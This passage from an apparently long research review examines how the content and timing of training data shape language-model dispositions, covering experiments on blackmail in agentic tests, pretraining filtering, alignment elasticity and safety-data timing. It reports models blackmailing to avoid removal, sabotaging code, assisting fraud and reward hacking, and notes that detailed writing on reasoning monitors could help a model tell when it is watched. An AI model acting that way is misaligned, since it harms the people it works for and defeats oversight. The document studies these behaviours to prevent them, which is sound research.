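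Resemblance to the test can't explain it either. In another dataset, of just 3 million tokens, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. Training on it worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of transcripts that resembled the test, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its conduct. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19% instead of about 1%.

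Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can be more effective than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two works best. Baines and colleagues give a reason to keep the demonstrations. Their charter had seven rules, but their fine-tuning examples covered only five. Documents about the whole charter raised compliance with the other two rules from 19% to 53% in their largest model, and from 26% to 37% in a model with 27 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with the same amount of description, the gains shrank in both models. The two sets of results are compatible, because Anthropic's best transcripts contained both reasons and examples.

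### The remedy and the suspected origin

The stories and documents reduced blackmail, but this doesn't show where the blackmail came from. Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely learned" its expectations about AI from science fiction, but they didn't train a model without science fiction to test this. Stories about virtuous AI might have reduced blackmail just as much if Claude had learned it from thrillers about human blackmailers. The prompt may have contributed too. In one published transcript, the model has the goal of serving American interests and writes that it couldn't do so if it were removed.

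The case against the other two explanations is also incomplete. The researchers point out that misbehaviour declined during reinforcement learning even in a model that had not trained on the new documents. But they used training tasks chosen to make the model less harmful, so the decline doesn't rule out the possibility that other tasks contribute to misbehaviour.

The filtered model of Tice and colleagues gives more direct evidence of where misaligned behaviour originates. Although its training data contained very little about AI, it still made misaligned choices 31% of the time on one set of questions and 22% on the other. Text about AI therefore seems to be one of several sources of such behaviour, and some of the remaining misaligned choices may be guesses. The model was much smaller than Claude and answered two-choice questions instead of acting, so these percentages can't be applied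 to the blackmail tests.

Kutasov and colleagues note that they worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, that they don't fully understand why the documents work, and that other developers may get different results. They don't claim that the method would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards. Their tests also cover only certain kinds of misconduct, so a low blackmail rate is weak evidence about a model's conduct in general. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described four other failures in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

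### Objections to the hypothesis and to filtering

Some critics think the hypothesis misses the main danger. A capable system with almost any goal can pursue it better with more power, and could work this out without reading it in a story. The passage about a man dying of thirst, which ranked second for the shutdown reply, suggests that human writing about survival might be enough. If the critics are right, better training text might improve today's models but make little difference to much more capable ones. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* responds to readers who feared that the group's scenario about dangerous AI might help bring such AI about, and says the group is not too concerned. Defenders of the hypothesis reply that knowing deception is possible is different from expecting an AI to deceive, and that training text could affect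 the expectation even if every capable model acquires the knowledge. The experiments can't settle this, because they all used models much less capable than the systems the critics have in mind.

Objections to filtering are more practical. Developers want models to help with safety research and advise people on the risks of AI, so the models need to know about those risks. Filtering might also remove the early signs of misalignment that researchers can now observe in weaker models, while leaving the causes in place. And if flawed training rewards a model for cheating, a model that has learned nothing about reward hacking might conclude that it is the kind of AI that cheats, whereas one that knows about reward hacking could treat the cheating as a known defect of the training task. The experiment with harmful advice does not clearly support this last concern, since the filtered model was not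 consistently easier to corrupt than the others, but that experiment did not test a flawed reward.

Tice and colleagues suggest adding good examples, putting existing accounts of AI misbehaviour in a better context, and filtering out only text that is especially harmful. Their example of harmful text is detailed writing about how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

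## Early and late data, and what later training preserves

In their main experiment, Tice and colleagues spread the synthetic documents throughout training, so the result doesn't show whether their timing matters. To test that, researchers have to keep the documents the same and move them to a different point in the run. They also have to measure the effect both before and after post-training, because documents that change a base model a lot may have little effect left afterward.

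### Passages from the first and last quarters

Wei and colleagues ran such a test on memorized text. They trained six more Hubble models with 1 billion parameters each, using 100 billion tokens per model. They inserted the texts only in the first half of training for one model, only in the second half for another, and in a single quarter for each of the other four.

The model that was given the texts only in the first quarter of training showed no memorization of them by the end, and snapshots taken during training show that a model can forget such texts once they stop appearing. The model that was given the texts in the last quarter memorized more of them, and could reproduce more, than a model that was given them evenly throughout training.

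Moving the copies into one quarter also puts them closer together. A text with 256 copies appears about once every 390 million tokens if the copies are spread evenly, and once every 98 million tokens if they are all in one quarter. This closer spacing might explain why the last quarter did better than even spacing, but not why the first and last quarters differed, because the copies were equally close together in both. Position itself seems to matter, at least for verbatim text. The one-parameter model of training predicts the same pattern. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, as in the earlier example, the last quarter has about 96% of the weight and the first quarter practically none.

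Wei and colleagues advise developers to put sensitive text early in training so that the model forgets it. If models forget dispositions the way they forget passages, a developer who wants documents about good conduct to have a lasting effect should put them late. But a disposition learned early may last because later documents keep supporting it. An early story could also affect what the model learns from later ones, and testing whether the model can recite the story would not detect this.

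### The same kind of document at three stages

Tice and colleagues compared three versions of their intervention, once with documents about well-behaved AI and once with documents about misbehaving AI:

| Version | Synthetic tokens | Where they appeared | Share of the text at that stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | Pretraining and midtraining | 1% |
| Midtraining only | 500 million | The last 50 billion tokens | 1% |
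| Final stage only | 500 million | An extra billion tokens after midtraining | 50% |

(They describe the final stage as the last 1% of training, but one billion tokens out of 551 billion is closer to 0.2%.)

Before post-training, the later in training the model began seeing the documents, the more they changed its choices. This was true of both good and bad examples, even though the two late versions contained only about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, the order changed for the good examples. The model that had seen them throughout training made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that had seen them only in the final stage and about 35% for the unfiltered model. The two-point gap between the first two models comes from single training runs and is too small to show that the effects of early documents survive post-training better.

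The "throughout" and "midtraining only" models received the same synthetic documents in midtraining, but the "throughout" model had also seen another 5 billion tokens of them during pretraining. The comparison therefore tests the effect of adding early documents to late ones. Before post-training, the early documents brought no visible benefit, possibly because a model that already predicts that AI systems will behave well learns little from further examples. That wouldn't explain why the "throughout" model ended up behind. None of the models saw the documents only in pretraining, so we don't know whether early documents would have had a lasting effect by themselves.

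Late insertion also reduced the models' abilities slightly less than using good examples throughout. On seven standard tests after post-training, the average score was 0.49 for the unfiltered model, 0.47 for both late versions and 0.45 for the model with good examples throughout. Late insertion is also much cheaper, since a developer can apply it to an existing base model.

Three things could explain the strong effect of late documents. First, little other text follows to weaken their effect. Second, their share of the text rose from 1% to 50% in the final stage, though this can't explain the difference between the first two versions, because the share was 1% in both. Third, Tice and colleagues refreshed the learning rate at the start of midtraining, so late documents could still cause large updates.

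Three training runs could separate these explanations. Each would start from the same pretrained model and train it at a constant learning rate on the same 50 billion tokens of ordinary text and 500 million tokens of synthetic documents. One run would put the documents in a dense block at the start, another would put the same block at the end, and the third would spread them evenly. A difference between the two block runs would show the effect of lateness, since the documents are equally concentrated in both. If only lateness mattered, the evenly spread documents should give a result between those two, so a result outside that range would suggest that concentration matters too. Repeating all three runs with a falling learning rate would show how much the results depend on the schedule. Each version would need several runs, with tests before and after post-training.

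### Late data for code and mathematics

Studies of midtraining for skills don't show a consistent advantage for late data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* varied when computer code was added to the training mixture and how much of the mixture was code. The models had 70 and 160 million parameters and trained on 128 billion tokens. When code was added early, a mixture with 80% code gave the best predictions on code. When it was added after 105 billion tokens, 80% was substantially worse than 10%.

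Performance fell as the start moved from 42 to 63 and then 84 billion tokens, even though the share of code rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%. The total amount of code also rose, from about 8.6 billion tokens to about 13 billion, so a shortage of examples doesn't explain the decline. The paper suggests that models have a "plasticity window", after which they adapt less easily to a large amount of specialised text.

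The learning rate is another possible explanation. It followed a cosine curve, falling as training went on. If it fell to zero by the end, it would be at about 98% of its peak after 12 billion tokens and only about 8% after 105 billion. Smaller updates could then partly explain the apparent loss of plasticity. They wouldn't easily explain why more code was worse than less at the same late start, unless the sudden change of text caused damage that the remaining training was too short to repair.

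Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found that later midtraining was better. They gave a model with 3 billion parameters the same mixture of mathematics, code and science at three points. Two were late phases of ordinary pretraining, and the third came after the model had also trained on long documents. These are its scores on three tests:

| Start of midtraining | Mathematics | Science | Code |
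|---|---|---|---|
| After phase 3 | 65.9 | 19.5 | 7.1 |
| After phase 4 | 61.7 | 17.9 | 7.9 |
| After training on long documents | 77.4 | 25.9 | 10.4 |

Mathematics and science scores got slightly worse between phases 3 and 4 and improved only after the training on long documents, so lateness alone is a poor explanation for them. Midtraining taught the models to write longer chains of reasoning, so it may have helped that the model could already handle long text. Runwal and colleagues also point out that the last version may have been a stronger model to start with, and that they tested the timing on only one model.

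Results about skills may not apply to dispositions. A small model has to learn many new patterns to predict code well, and a late start leaves it little time. Choosing the aligned option in a short scenario may require much less learning, if a short burst of documents only has to change which familiar character the model expects an AI assistant to be. That would explain why late documents had a strong effect in Tice and colleagues' experiment while late code had a weak one. It would also suggest that late documents work best for behaviour the model already understands, but nobody has tested this directly.

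### Which text moves a model towards its final state

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, examined the importance of different stages without choosing a skill to test. They treated the finished model as a destination and measured how much closer each training example brought the parameters to it. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters before an update, $\Delta_t$ for the update and $\theta^\star$ for the final parameters, the contribution of a batch of text is

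$$\lVert\theta^\star-\theta_t\rVert^2-\lVert\theta^\star-\theta_{t+1}\rVert^2 = 2\Delta_t\cdot(\theta^\star-\theta_t)-\lVert\Delta_t\rVert^2.$$

An example's contribution is positive if its update moves the model closer to its final parameters and negative if it moves the model further away. Nishida and colleagues estimated these contributions from saved snapshots of 18 Pythia models. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000 and then declined. Almost no examples had a negative contribution until about step 70,000, but 8% to 10% did by the end of training.

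The kinds of text that contributed most also changed, with literature relatively prominent early on and science and computing more prominent later. Difficult text mattered most in the middle of training, when the fifth of examples with the highest perplexity accounted for about 25% of the contribution, up from 20%. This is modest evidence that surprising text has more effect, but only at that stage.

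The decline at the end comes partly from how the measure works. Suppose a model has one parameter, which starts at 0 and ends at 10. A step from 0 to 1 reduces the squared distance to the final value from 100 to 81, a contribution of 19. A step from 9 to 10 is just as long but reduces it from 1 to 0, a contribution of 1. A low contribution therefore doesn't mean that late text has little effect on behaviour. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge that distance between parameters doesn't directly measure changes in behaviour. When they measured influence on particular subjects instead, they did not consistently find the shift from literature to science. Their results don't show that novels used early in training determine how a model responds to shutdown.

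### Do models spring back?

An effect that is large at the end of pretraining still has to survive what comes next. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that further training tends to return a model to the habits it learned in pretraining, because the pretraining data so greatly outnumber the data used for alignment. They call this tendency elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the stiff spring a little and the weak one a lot, and the size of a dataset plays the part of the stiffness:

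$$|D_1|\,\Delta_1 \approx |D_2|\,\Delta_2.$$

Here $|D_1|$ and $|D_2|$ are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ are the changes in how well the model fits each after a little further training. If the pretraining dataset is 10,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, the model's fit to the alignment data should change about 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

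Ji and colleagues derive this result for a model that compresses all the datasets together, under an assumption about how often different responses occur. The derivation does not account for the order of training, so it describes how the amount of data affects persistence but leaves out the advantage that late data can have. In practice, alignment data come last, which may be why a relatively small amount can change a model's behaviour.

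In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned base models on three equal parts of a dataset and saved a snapshot after each part. They then trained later snapshots on answers written by earlier ones, and earlier snapshots on answers written by later ones. The loss was lower for later snapshots trained on earlier answers in all 27 comparisons, though in one the figures were 0.1719 and 0.1721. The researchers concluded that returning towards the original model is easier than moving away from it. But the two directions used different answers, and the earlier snapshots may have written text that is easier for any model to predict, which would also lower the loss.

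In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues tested whether stronger training leads to a faster reversal. They first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the initial examples started out better, fell faster and ended up worse. The fall was steeper at first in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The steep fall could have a simpler cause than elasticity, because when a model gives unsafe answers a very low probability, each unsafe training example produces a larger update. This doesn't obviously explain the more striking result, that the models with the most initial training ended up below the others.

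The experiment doesn't show that a model drifts back when the later data are unrelated, because its later training opposed the earlier training. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea of elasticity to single examples and reports that some examples in later training trigger much more reversion than others.

### When to introduce safety data

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested whether the effects of pretraining data persist through harmless later training. They trained four models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model saw only safe text throughout. The other three also saw harmful web text that a separate model had rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. They added this material from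 the beginning of training, after 20% or after 60%, and used only safe text until then.

Each model was tested for how often it went along with harmful requests at three stages: straight after pretraining, after training on example conversations, and after further training on school mathematics problems. Straight after pretraining, the models that started the safety material 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining did best, and the model that had seen only safe text did worst. The 20% and 60% starts kept their advantage after the example conversations. After the mathematics training, starting at 20% gave the best results and starting at the beginning also did well, but starting at 60% no longer had an advantage.

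The best time also depended on how the models generated text. In some versions, Sam and colleagues inserted a tag into harmful training text. When generating an answer, they kept ten candidate continuations and discarded the half that the model rated most likely to lead to the tag. With this method, starting at the beginning was best at all three stages. Models that had started earlier also distinguished safe from harmful text more clearly in their internal states, especially if the training text had the tags. Early data may therefore give a model a clearer concept of harm without making it act on that concept in ordinary use.

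Starting earlier also means the model sees more safety data. Safety data was in the mixture for 600 billion tokens of training in the first version, 480 billion in the second and 240 billion in the third. Sam and colleagues reply that more of it didn't consistently make models safer, so the amount can't be the whole explanation. That's a fair point, but an experiment that kept the amount of safety data the same for each starting point would be more convincing. Refusing a user's harmful request is also a different disposition from accepting shutdown, so the best time to start may differ between them.

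### A stance that faded

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) gives the clearest example of a large effect that didn't last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant on about 2,500 synthetic documents that favoured animal welfare, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. A judge model scored both copies' responses to 26 new questions involving animals. They then trained both copies on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals and tested them again.

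| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents' advantage fell from 36 points to 6, and then to half a point, which was not statistically significant. Testing only the first row would have missed this decline. The first row also doesn't show that the document format caused the difference, because the documents contained much more text than the answers, about 5.1 million tokens against 0.19 million.

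Forgetting only partly explains why the two scores converged. Between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, both copies improved, and the copy trained on questions and answers improved more. Ordinary instructions contain little about animals, but they can teach a model to give fuller answers, which may score better. The score therefore reflects both the model's stance and its general ability to answer questions.

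Tice and colleagues' models kept much of their advantage through 2.15 million example conversations, whereas 5,000 unrelated examples removed the advantage in Brazilek and Tidmarsh's model. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training might explain the difference, because they added their documents to a finished assistant and Tice and colleagues started from base models. But order is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because when Brazilek and Tidmarsh started from a base model in another experiment, ordinary instruction training still greatly reduced its compassion score. Tice and colleagues also used about a hundred times as much synthetic text even in their late versions, trained the whole model instead of a small set of added weights, and tested it with a choice between two answers.

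Part of the wider effect did last in another comparison. Documents about animals made a model more compassionate towards people than documents about urban density did, and the difference was still significant after instruction training. This result doesn't contradict the table, because it came from a different test and control, but it shows that whether an effect persists can depend on what researchers compare it with.

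The kind of later training mattered too. In the experiment that started from a base model, reinforcement learning with an AI judge did not reduce the compassion score the way instruction training did. Runwal and colleagues offer a possible reason. In their models, midtraining changed more than 90% of the weights, while reinforcement learning changed about 5% and left the models' internal representations almost identical by a standard measure of similarity. But similar representations don't guarantee similar behaviour, since the same reinforcement learning raised scores on a hard science test by 17 to 28 points if midtraining had included science. So reinforcement learning could either bring out a disposition from earlier training or leave it unchanged.

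### Traces of training order

Two models with the same score can also differ internally. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) found that a model's internal state contains information about when it learned something. They took facts about 16,000 famous people, replaced the names with meaningless strings, and divided the people into six groups. They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on one group after another.

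A simple classifier could identify from the model's internal state whether a person belonged to the first or the last group more than 90% of the time, including for people the classifier had not trained on. The average internal states for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. Training the model on an earlier group again moved that group to the most recent end of the line. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of 5 also moved it in that direction, so a group's position partly reflects how often the model saw it as well as how recently. Differences in the model's confidence or loss didn't fully explain the pattern.

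The researchers then trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. This training didn't reward the model for retaining information about the original order, but the classifier's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Gradient descent seems to leave such a distinction in place if it doesn't interfere with the task.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a model to report which group a new name came from with about 80% accuracy. They studied only facts in fine-tuning, and their result doesn't show that a model normally uses this information. It does mean that equal test scores after further training are weak evidence that an earlier difference has disappeared. To find out whether a faded disposition could return, researchers could give both animal-welfare models a few new compassionate examples and see whether the one trained on documents changes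 faster.
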